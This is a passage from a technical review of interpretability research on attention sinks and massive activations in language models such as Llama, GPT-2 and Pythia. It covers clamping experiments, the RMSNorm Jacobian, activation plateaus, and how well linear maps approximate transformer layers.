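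Experiments on language models confirm the first step, from the spike to the sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes an edit to Llama-3-8B that removed the first feed-forward block's entire output, only at BOS. The BOS vector is normally hundreds of times longer than those of other tokens, but after the edit its length stayed within a factor of two of theirs. The share of heads with a sink at BOS fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. However, the removed output included more than the massive activations.

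*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) tests a narrower change, to the keys alone, in models that process sound and video as well as text. Zeroing the largest dimension of the sink tokens' keys greatly reduced the attention to those tokens and lowered scores on two audiovisual benchmarks. Changing where attention goes can therefore harm a model even if the value vectors at that layer stay the same. However, Shi and colleagues found that moderately weakening the sink improved models, while removing it completely made them worse.

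### Clamping three dimensions in three models

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured attention and loss in three models after removing massive activations. Two of them kept their sinks but no longer predicted well, so destruction of the sink does not explain the damage in those models.

Li chose the three dimensions with massive activations in each model and clamped them for every token at every layer boundary, either to zero or to the dimension's median in that layer. Since almost all tokens are ordinary, the median should be an ordinary value, so both versions remove the spikes. The test used only eight sequences of 128 tokens, each starting with BOS. The table gives the average attention to BOS and the prediction loss. Li lists the losses without model names, so matching them to GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, in that order, is an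 assumption.

| Model | Clamped dimensions | Attention to BOS, before → after | Loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |
| GPT-2 | 138, 378, 447 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 130, 357, 966 | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |

The sink disappears only in Llama-3-8B, but all three models lose most of their ability to predict text. Llama's loss is higher than the 11.8 that uniform guessing would give, while the other two models remain somewhat better than guessing. Clamping three random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18 and left Llama's attention to BOS unchanged to three decimals. As in most of the earlier experiments, these controls change the same number of dimensions but not by the same amount.

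In Llama, the attention that had gone to BOS spread across many tokens instead of moving to another sink. The average entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention, rose from 1.37 to 3.84. Perfectly even attention to all visible tokens would give about 3.88 in sequences of this length, so the rise suggests that many heads lost their normal patterns. Li calls the effect surgical because the average attention that tokens give to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed (from 0.047 to 0.044 and from 0.046 to 0.040). But perfectly even attention would give similar figures, about 0.042 and 0.035, so these averages don't show that the heads kept their normal patterns.

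Li also calculated a Kreiss constant for the attention matrices, a lower bound on how much applying the same matrix repeatedly can temporarily amplify differences between tokens. In Llama it rose from 1.41 to 7.44, about the same as for matrices whose weights Li had shuffled within each row. In GPT-2 it rose only from 1.94 to 2.40, and in Pythia it fell from 1.63 to 1.14. Li concludes that the sink in Llama dampens such growth. The calculation uses only the attention weights, without value vectors or feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't measure how errors grow in the full model.

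The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear is a poor guide to whether one causes the other. Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. Of these models, only GPT-2 and Pythia keep the sink without the massive activations, even though the massive activations appear first in both.

Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and encodes position entirely by rotating queries and keys, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. Because the experiment compares only one RMSNorm model with two LayerNorm models, it cannot separate the effect of normalization from that of other differences, such as Llama-3-8B being about 20 times larger than Pythia-410m.

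### The sink circuit of GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, explain how GPT-2 can produce a sink in a different way. GPT-2 adds a learned bias *b* to every query, which the LLaMA models don't have. Leaving out the bias that it also adds to the keys, the score that token *t* gives to token *j* is

$$q_t \cdot k_j = (W_Q \tilde h_t)\cdot k_j + b\cdot k_j$$

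where $\tilde h_t$ is the normalized vector of token *t*. The second term doesn't depend on *t*, so it raises or lowers the score of token *j* by the same amount for all later tokens. In most of the deeper layers it is unusually large for the first token.

GPT-2's attention to the first token comes from the learned vector that the model adds to mark that token's position. The first feed-forward block turns this vector into massive activations in a few dimensions. The key weights convert large inputs in those dimensions into keys that match the query bias. The researchers tested each part of this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, math problems and computer code. They measured the average attention in layers 4 to 11 from the second half of each text to the first token.

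| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Processed position signals of the first two tokens swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
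| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Key weights of three massive dimensions set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Key weights of three random dimensions set to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The sink depends on the position signal, not on which word comes first. The two swaps also show that later layers use this signal only after the first feed-forward block has processed it. No single part of the circuit produces the whole sink, since removing the query biases leaves almost half of it and removing the key weights for the massive dimensions leaves about two-thirds. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models that lack one or another of these parts still develop sinks, so other architectures must produce them differently.

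One row is hard to reconcile with Li's result. Removing the key weights for three massive dimensions weakened GPT-2's sink by a third, but when Li clamped three massive dimensions in the residual stream, the sink did not weaken. Normalization may explain the difference. When only the key weights are zero, the spikes stay in the residual stream and LayerNorm still shrinks all the other values at the first token, so little is left to form a key. Clamping removes the spikes before LayerNorm, so the other values grow. If those values carry part of the position signal, their larger contribution could make up for the missing spikes. This could be tested by repeating Li's experiment with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. If the explanation is right, the sink should then weaken. The studies also used different texts, sequence lengths and averages, which may account for some of the disagreement.

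### What different deletions can explain

Clamping harms GPT-2 far more than a single deletion does. Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations once, which increased its loss by only 0.005, while Li's clamping increased it by 4.5. The two edits change different tokens and act at different numbers of layers, so the gap has several possible explanations.

After a single deletion, later blocks may partly rebuild the spikes. Ran-Milo and colleagues observed that GPT-2's later feed-forward blocks process the position signal much as the first does, though more weakly. Clamping would prevent this rebuilding by removing the values again at every boundary. But losing the sink cannot explain the damage from clamping, because the sink was still there.

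The three dimensions may also matter at ordinary tokens. Clamping erases their values at every token, while zeroing the massive activations once leaves the ordinary values unchanged. This is plausible because Kovaleva and colleagues severely damaged GPT-2 by disabling six of its outlier dimensions at every token.

A third possibility is that the sink remains but becomes harmful. After clamping, tokens still give BOS 55% of their attention in GPT-2 and 71% in Pythia, but the heads now compute its value vector from a different normalized vector. If that value vector is no longer small, every sink head adds a large unwanted vector at every token, as in the single-head experiment when the sink received an ordinary value. Measuring the length of the BOS value vectors before and after clamping would show whether they grow.

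Clamping the dimensions only at BOS, and in a separate run only at the other tokens, would distinguish the last two explanations. Clamping at BOS should reproduce most of the damage if it comes from the sink's value vector, and clamping at the other tokens should do so if it comes from information at those tokens.

For the LLaMA models, there is much stronger evidence that the damage starts at the spike token. A single deletion at one or two tokens ruins their predictions, and removing one block's contribution at BOS eliminates the sink in Llama-3-8B. Clamping may do further damage at ordinary tokens, but the collapse doesn't depend on it. It is still unclear how much of the collapse comes from attention moving away from the spike token and how much comes from the change in that token's value vector.

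*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the value vector a larger role. It argues that sinks and massive activations both limit how much information attention mixes between tokens. A sink reduces mixing among ordinary tokens by drawing their attention away from each other, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the rest. When an intervention completely suppressed the massive activations, removing the sink token's value vector brought the attention sink back.

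This result is difficult to explain if the spikes are needed only to give the sink a distinctive key, because removing a value vector doesn't directly change any key or query in the same layer. It can change them in later layers, though. Without the value vector, heads no longer copy the first token's content to other tokens, so the queries of those tokens may stay close enough to normal to match the sink again. In that case, part of the sink's collapse after a deletion would come from unwanted content that had already spread. But restoring the sink doesn't necessarily restore good predictions, since GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks in Li's experiment and still failed.

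## Why small changes to massive activations do little and deletion does much

Replacing the massive activations at the first token of LLaMA2-7B with their means does almost no harm, while deleting them ruins the model. Deletion is a change about 19 times larger, but size alone doesn't explain the jump from no measurable damage to complete failure.

Normalization explains much of the difference between small changes and deletion, because a change to the massive activations can affect other tokens only if it changes the normalized vector of the token that has them. For a single normalization step, we can easily calculate both the change estimated from the Jacobian and the actual change.

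### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Without its learned gains, RMSNorm turns a vector *h* into $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$. A small change in dimension *j* affects output *i* in two ways. It changes $h_i$ directly if *i* and *j* are the same dimension, and it changes the length by which RMSNorm divides every dimension. The derivative has one term for each effect:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i}{\partial h_j} = \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{\delta_{ij}}{\lVert h\rVert} - \frac{h_i h_j}{\lVert h\rVert^3}\right)$$

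Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. If $\hat h$ is *h* scaled to length one, the whole matrix is

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \hat h \hat h^\top\right)$$

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) give the same formula in *Chaos in reason* and note that LayerNorm's Jacobian has the same structure once the mean is subtracted.

The fraction in front makes the response shrink as the vector grows. In the illustrative vector from the previous section, with spikes of 2,600 and 1,500 and 4,094 other values of about 0.5, the length is 3,002 and the fraction is 64/3,002, or about 0.021. At an ordinary token of length 32, the fraction is 2, or 94 times larger. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proves that with learned gains, the response is at most this fraction times the largest gain.

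The bracket cancels the part of any change that points along *h*, because that part only changes the vector's length, and RMSNorm undoes changes in length.

### Shrinking and deleting both spikes

Deleting both spikes is a change of length 3,002 that points almost along *h*, at an angle of 0.6 degrees. The part perpendicular to *h* has length 32, and multiplying this by 0.021 gives a predicted change of about 0.7 in the normalized vector. The actual change is 90, because the deletion turns the vector by more than 89 degrees.

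The table compares the two for other changes to the same vector. All lengths in the last three columns refer to one token.

| Change to both spikes | Length of the change | Change in normalized vector, predicted | Change in normalized vector, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 3,002 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Reduced by 5.5% | 165 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Halved | 1,501 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Reduced to a tenth | 2,702 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
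| Reduced to a hundredth | 2,972 | 0.68 | 50 |
| Set to zero | 3,002 | 0.68 | 90 |

Doubling the spikes and deleting them change the activations by the same amount in opposite directions. A linear map would respond equally strongly to both, but the actual response to deletion is about 260 times larger.

The error follows a simple rule. Let *s* be the part of the vector in the two spike dimensions and *r* the rest. If both spikes shrink to a fraction *c* of their size, then

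$$\text{predicted} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}\,(1-c), \qquad \text{true} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}\,\frac{1-c}{c}$$

The second formula holds as long as the spikes are still much larger than everything else, and the true change is then 1/*c* times the predicted one. The prediction is therefore too small by a factor of 2 when the spikes are halved and by a factor of 10 when they shrink to a tenth of their size. Including second derivatives raises the prediction in the latter case from 0.61 to only about 1.2, still far below the true change of 6.1.

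The normalized vector becomes sensitive to the size of the spikes only when they have shrunk to about 1% of their original size. At that point they are about as large as the rest of the vector combined, which has a length of 32. Shrinking the spikes by one unit changes the normalized vector by about 0.0002 when they are at full size, but by about 2 when they are near zero, as at an ordinary token. Nearly half of the vector's total rotation happens as the spikes shrink from 1% of their original size to zero.

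These figures also help answer whether spike tokens are more sensitive per unit of change, which controls matched only in the number of values changed cannot settle. Averaged over the whole deletion, the normalized vector changes by 0.03 per unit, far less than the 2 per unit for a small change at an ordinary token. At the input to the next block, deletion therefore has a large effect because the change is enormous, not because the spike token is unusually sensitive per unit.

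### Changing only one spike

The Jacobian's predictions are much more accurate when the ratio between the spikes changes. Deleting only the smaller spike turns the vector by 30 degrees; the predicted change is 28 and the true change is 33. Deleting only the larger one turns it by 60 degrees; the predicted change is 28 and the true change is 64. Part of each deletion is perpendicular to *h*, and the first derivatives capture that part.

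Deleting the super weight of Llama-7B shrinks a massive activation by 75%. The damage may come partly from a change in the ratio between massive activations, which can happen because a super weight writes to a single dimension. In the illustrative vector, shrinking only the larger spike by 75% would change the normalized vector by 40, while shrinking both spikes by 75% would change it by only about 2.

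The ratio also matters for mean replacement. If the two largest activations of LLaMA2-7B rise and fall together, replacing them with their means typically changes the normalized vector by about 0.04. Even if one rose by its standard deviation of 141 while the other fell by 83, the normalized vector, which has length 64, would change by only about 3. At an ordinary token whose hidden state has length 32, a perpendicular change of about the same size, 160, would change the normalized vector by 81. The calculation agrees with the finding that mean replacement is harmless, and it doesn't require the activations to be exactly constant.

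### Other measurements

If normalization saturates in this way, making the spikes larger should add almost nothing. In the illustrative vector, letting both spikes grow without limit would change the normalized vector by at most 0.7. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, the rule that continually shrinks weights during training. Its largest activation reached 12,275, versus 3,818 in the standard model, but its attention sinks were weaker and its perplexity was slightly worse (10.4 versus 10.1). Removing weight decay changes more than the spikes, so the comparison can't isolate their effect, but it provides no evidence that larger spikes are more useful.

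Deleting several dimensions together can also have a larger effect than the sum of deleting each one alone. In a partly trained Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that deleting any one of the three main spike dimensions lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.08, although the separate effects add up to at most 0.045.

Gradients offer a more direct test. The gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream passes backward through the same RMSNorm Jacobian. In models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, Chen, Lin and Yao found that this step shrank the gradient most at the token with the longest input vector, which was almost always the first. McClendon and colleagues report that the gradient multiplied by the root mean square of the token's vector stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 when they deleted large channels one at a time. This is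 weaker evidence, because deleting the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have varied about as little even if the gradient did not depend on the root mean square.

### Limits of the calculation

The whole model can respond strongly to a change even when the normalization step responds weakly. Chen, Lin and Yao measured how strongly the loss depends on each token's normalized vector. In most of the models they tested, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times larger than the average over the next 31 tokens, because so many later tokens attend to the first one.

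The two effects partly cancel. If the 94-fold reduction from the example applied to these models, a small change to the first token's residual stream would have between about one-ninth of the effect on the loss and about the same effect as a change at another early token. The lower figure may be closer for a single text, because the researchers added up the gradients of a whole batch before measuring their length. This raises the first token's measured effect relative to other tokens if its gradients point in similar directions across texts. Either way, the large derivative at the normalized input becomes smaller in the residual stream.

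The example also leaves out the learned gains. In a model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues found a gain of 0.69 for the largest channel and a median gain of about 1.25, so including the gains would change the example's figures but not the pattern. Leaving out the rest of the network is more serious, because errors can build up as every later block normalizes the edited vector again.

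The result does not apply to outlier dimensions that are moderately large at every token. Suppose an ordinary token has a value of 20 in one dimension and the rest of its vector has a length of 32. Deleting that value changes the normalized vector by 35, compared with the Jacobian's estimate of 29. The estimate is reasonably close because the dimension doesn't dominate the vector. The damage in BERT comes from many moderate changes, one at each token and layer, so it needs a different explanation.

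Deleting a spike, then, can break the model because the change is very large, even if the derivative at that token is not. Gradually shrinking the spikes in LLaMA2-7B would test this. If normalization is the main reason for the collapse, perplexity should stay nearly normal when both spikes are halved, and rise sharply when they are somewhere between a tenth and a hundredth of their original size.

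### Pushing ordinary activations in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually changed the residual stream of GPT-2 small at an ordinary token, the last in a ten-token text, before the model's second layer. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In one version, they rotated the residual stream vector toward a random direction and kept its length constant.

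The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. The researchers call this range of little change an activation plateau. It appeared around vectors the model had computed from real text. When the researchers started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used the same model, layer and token position, but pushed the vector in a straight line, in 100 steps of length 0.5. The vectors were typically about 56 long. Over 1,000 pushes of each kind, the response in the last layer was steepest after an average push of 20.6 toward another real activation and 26.2 toward a random one.

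These distances are large for an ordinary token and small for a spike token. A perpendicular push of length 27 turns a vector of length 32 by 40 degrees, while turning the illustrative spike vector by the same angle would take a push of about 2,500. But the 40-degree figure comes from the last of ten tokens, and GPT-2's massive activations occur only at the first. These experiments therefore give evidence about large changes in general but don't test changes to a spike token.

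### Real and random directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that pushes toward other real activations left the plateau earlier than pushes toward random ones. They had expected this from the theory of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap creates interference, so the model would need to suppress small errors while still responding to real features. Two real activations differ in relatively few features, so a push from one toward the other should cross the error-correction threshold sooner.

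Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Pushing one activation toward another also removes part of the original vector, because the direction of the push is the target minus the original. They separated the two effects by pushing along the difference between two unrelated activations. They tested about 2 million tokens, applying pushes of length 0 to 101 just before the seventh layer. Two activations at that point are 81.59 apart on average.

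Pushes that subtracted the original activation changed the predictions more, whether the target was real or random. Without the subtraction, the gap between real and random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post saying that the effect of the subtraction might largely explain the earlier result. The new experiment also showed plateaus, usually followed by a more nearly linear rise.

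Lee and Heimersheim relate the effect of subtraction to earlier work in which removing a feature changed the output far more than doubling it. The illustrative spike vector shows the same asymmetry, but normalization may not cause it at ordinary tokens, where no single feature dominates the vector's length. Lee and Heimersheim also perturbed the activations at all 128 token positions at once, so their averages don't distinguish the effect at the first token from the effect at the other 127.

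### Where the plateaus come from

Plateaus also appear in models other than GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of texts and moved the last token's vector gradually from one text's activation to the other's, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one pair, both texts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". The output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed almost constant while the vector was near either text's activation and jumped in between.

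For pairs with similar meanings, such as clouds of "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, the jumps became sharper with model size and with training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

Normalization alone would not produce these plateaus. When a push is perpendicular to an ordinary vector, the normalized vector changes fastest at the start and more slowly as the push grows, the opposite of a plateau. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) tested a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm and got nearly the same curves. That model was originally trained with LayerNorm and lost it through fine-tuning, so normalization may still have shaped its weights.

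The plateaus come from the feed-forward blocks. They disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the outputs of all feed-forward blocks constant, but remained when they did the same with the attention blocks. Each additional layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump sharper. The feed-forward Jacobians were large at the jump and much smaller on either side of it. A Jacobian computed at a real activation therefore describes the flat part and can't be used to predict the jump.

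The response to small enough changes is close to linear, even across many layers. Jaca and colleagues made very small random changes to one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen. In the middle layers, the size of the effect grew as the size of the change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. The exponent for an exactly linear response would be 1.

### Mixtures of directions

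Models may still respond differently to real features than to other directions, but the effect is small. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared single directions with mixtures of two. They built one set of directions from pairs of prompts that differed in a single concept, such as gender or wealth. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they rotated the last token's vector and recorded the angle at which the response in a late layer crossed a threshold.

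Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amounts needed to cross the threshold along each direction alone, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the amounts in a mixture that just reaches it. The researchers fitted

$$\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{a_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If *p* is 2, the model responds to a mixture as readily as to either direction alone. A linear map gives this result when the two directions change the output in perpendicular ways. If *p* is greater than 2, a push along the mixture must be larger to have the same effect.

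In Gemma-2-9B, the average was 2.42 for the concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. The stricter control, differences between randomly paired real activations, gave 2.05. For two equally sensitive directions, a value of 2.42 means a push along an equal mixture of them must be only about 6% larger than a push along either one to have the same effect. The gap between concept and random directions held across models, layers and ways of measuring the response.

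It does not establish that plateaus are a form of error correction. A reader commenting on the 2024 post had already argued that a well-functioning model with linear features could have plateaus without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also accept that plateaus could reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to return slightly unusual activations to the model's normal range.

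## What uneven sensitivity does to local linear models of the layers

Researchers build linear models of transformer layers by fitting a matrix to recorded activations, differentiating a layer at one hidden state, freezing its nonlinear parts, or averaging derivatives over many texts. Massive activations can distort all of these models, but the distortion depends on which tokens are included in the calculation and how large a change the matrix is meant to describe. Very few of the studies tested for this distortion, so its size often has to be calculated.

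### Fitted maps and the weight of one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a single matrix can predict a layer's output from its input. They put the hidden states before the layer into a matrix *X* and those after it into a matrix *Y*, with one row per token. They then subtracted the average row from each matrix and divided each by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With the results written as $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, the linearity score is

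$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2$$

The squared entries of $\tilde Y$ sum to 1, so the score is the share of the output's total squared length that the best matrix *A* predicts. The scores were close to 1 in all the models tested, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models, and the main reported figure is 0.99.

The residual connection accounts for part of this. If a layer changes each token's vector by a tenth of its length, a matrix that just copies the input scores about 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues also note that each block adds little compared with the length of the stream. When they scored only what the layer had added, linearity fell significantly.

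Massive activations could account for another part. The fit minimizes the total squared error, so each token counts in proportion to its squared length. Suppose a sample contains one first token of length 3,000, about the length in LLaMA2-7B, and 1,000 ordinary tokens of length 32. The first token then makes up 90% of the total squared length (9.0 million of 10.0 million). Between the step-up and step-down blocks, the residual stream carries the massive activations almost unchanged, so the matrix only has to copy them. A matrix that did this and predicted nothing about the other 1,000 tokens would still score 0.90.

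| Ordinary tokens per spike token | Spike token's share of squared length | Share predicted for ordinary tokens at a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No spike tokens | 0% | 99% |
| 4,095 | 68% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 127 | 98.6% | 30% |

The last column assumes that the matrix reproduces the spike token exactly. In texts of 128 tokens, a matrix could then reach 0.99 while missing 70% of the squared length of all ordinary tokens. Subtracting the average row doesn't solve the problem, because it hardly shortens the spike token and may shorten the ordinary ones if they share a large component.

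Razzhigaev and colleagues do not state whether they included first tokens, so it is unclear how much spikes contributed to the 0.99. The lower score without the residual part doesn't show this either, because subtracting the input removes most of the spike along with everything else the layer copies. Computing the score with and without spike tokens would show how much they contribute. The layers that create and cancel the spikes would be especially informative, since copying the input doesn't predict their output well.

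In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the fitted maps have much larger errors on a few tokens than on the rest. The researchers suggest that rare features at these tokens trigger strongly nonlinear behavior. Spike tokens are obvious candidates, but the study doesn't identify the tokens with large errors.

Another experiment avoids the weighting problem by measuring the model's predictions. Removing some of the most linear layers, or replacing them with linear maps, changed performance little. But the replacement maps were trained further to imitate the original layers, so their success doesn't show that the first fitted matrix was accurate. And removing a layer may have little effect simply because the layer contributes little.

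Large values distort measures of similarity for the same reason. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few "rogue" dimensions, often just one to three, dominate cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors of two ordinary tokens share a value of 20 in one dimension, and the remaining parts are orthogonal and each have length 32, their cosine similarity is 400/(400 + 1,024), or 0.28. It rises to 0.77 if the shared value is −58, the median outlier in the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues studied. The first tokens of two unrelated texts, which both have spikes of 2,600 and 1,500, would reach 0.9999.

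Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dimensions that dominate similarity are often not the ones that matter most to the model's behavior. They recommend standardizing each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A single spike can spoil this correction. One value of 2,600 among 1,000 tokens gives its dimension a standard deviation of about 82, and dividing by 82 reduces an ordinary value of 0.5 to 0.006. It is therefore better to remove the spike tokens first.

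### Exact Jacobians at the last token

An exact Jacobian avoids this weighting problem because it describes one hidden state at a time. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the residual stream at the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText passages. For OLMo, they also analyzed the untrained model to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

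The first measure is the condition number, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. The singular values σ are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along different input directions, so κ is the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. The second measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that the matrix stretches most with the directions it maps them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. The table gives approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B, with layers counted from 0.

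| Layers | Condition number | Average self-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 10⁶ | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 0.56 |

A layer can have a high condition number without being extremely sensitive in any direction. In the trained models, the largest singular value was fairly stable across the middle and late layers, while the smallest collapsed in the early and late ones. So, at least in the late layers, the condition numbers are high mainly because the layers almost erase some directions.

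To follow a change through several layers, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the product:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If *k* directions transmit changes equally strongly and the others transmit nothing, the effective rank is *k*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For Gemma's full product, it was 5.9. For OLMo's, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterward, so training caused much of the fall.

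Small differences between directions can become very large over many layers. If every layer stretches one direction 20% more than another, the gap grows to a factor of 340 after 32 layers. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive through all the layers, but effective rank can be low even if every direction transmits something. A matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks the other 4,095 to a tenth of their size has an effective rank of only about 20.

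To test what causes the low rank, they also separated each layer's average Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, which would be zero if the eigenvectors were all perpendicular. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing the remainder with random matrices of the same overall size raised the rank to about 216. The low rank therefore depends on the remainder's trained structure, not just on its size.

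The researchers did not test for a link to massive activations, and they measured last tokens, which would seldom be spike tokens. They also passed each token's vector through an isolated copy of the layer. With no other tokens present, there is no attention sink, and each head has to give the token all of its attention. Li found that tokens in Llama-3-8B normally give themselves an average attention weight of only 0.047. If Llama 3.1 8B is similar, the isolated layer passes on the token's own value vector with about 20 times its usual weight. It also leaves out any change in where the token attends, so the measured spectra may differ from those of the layer in normal use.

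At a spike token, the Jacobian of a middle layer is probably close to the identity matrix, with a much lower condition number than at an ordinary token, because normalization weakens the block's response. In the illustrative vector with spikes of 2,600 and 1,500, the response is about 94 times weaker.

The step-up block should behave in the opposite way. In the quadratic account, the spike *F* is proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, where θ is the angle between the input and the trigger direction. Its steepest rate of change with respect to the incoming vector *h* is

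$$\frac{2F\tan\theta}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

For a spike of 2,600, an angle of 45 degrees and an input of length 32, the rate is about 160. The angle and length are only illustrative. The rate falls to zero if the input points exactly along the trigger direction.

Even a Jacobian measured at the spike token would miss much of the effect of deleting the spike if it covered only that token. Most of the damage occurs at later tokens, and predicting it requires the derivatives of their vectors with respect to the first token's vector, which don't exist in an isolated layer.

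### Detached Jacobians

A linear map can reproduce a model's output without predicting how the output responds to a change. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, another version of the paper on equivalent linear mappings, builds such a map by freezing the model's nonlinear parts. For one text, Golden fixes the divisor in each RMSNorm, the output of the SiLU gate and the attention weights at the values they had when the model processed it. The remaining calculation is linear in the token embeddings $x_i$:

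$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\, x_i$$

Each $J_i^+$ is the detached Jacobian for one token, and *y* is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation of the reconstruction error was about a millionth of the output's. Multiplying the same model's ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings did not reproduce the output, because the ordinary Jacobian measures how the output responds to small changes in the embeddings.

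A step-up block shows why the match doesn't extend to other inputs. Its output grows with the square of the input's component along the trigger direction, so increasing that component by 10% increases the output by 21%. First derivatives predict a 20% increase, while a detached Jacobian predicts 10% because it holds one of the two multiplied factors fixed.

The error can be larger in the normalization step. The detached map freezes RMSNorm's divisor, so it multiplies every change to the illustrative vector by 0.021. If both spikes shrink by 5.5%, it predicts a change of 3.5 in the normalized vector, whereas the exact Jacobian correctly predicts 0.04. If both spikes are set to zero, the detached map predicts a change of 64, much closer to the true 90 than the exact Jacobian's 0.7. But it captures only the loss of the spikes and misses the 94-fold growth of all the other values.

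Golden found that the first token's detached Jacobian has the largest singular values, and suggests that information about position has become mixed with meaning. Massive activations and attention sinks also usually occur at the first token, but Golden did not test whether they cause the large singular values.

A detached Jacobian can still influence a model's output on texts other than the one it was computed for. In a pilot experiment, Golden took the detached Jacobian from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the same layer while models processed other texts. Given the prompt "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then described the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrix contains usable content, but not that it predicts how the model responds to a perturbation.

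### A 32-dimensional model of steering

One of the most successful local linear models predicts only how strongly the output reacts to steering at each layer. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output in a chosen direction, such as toward more positive sentiment. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) asked whether a small linear model could make this prediction.

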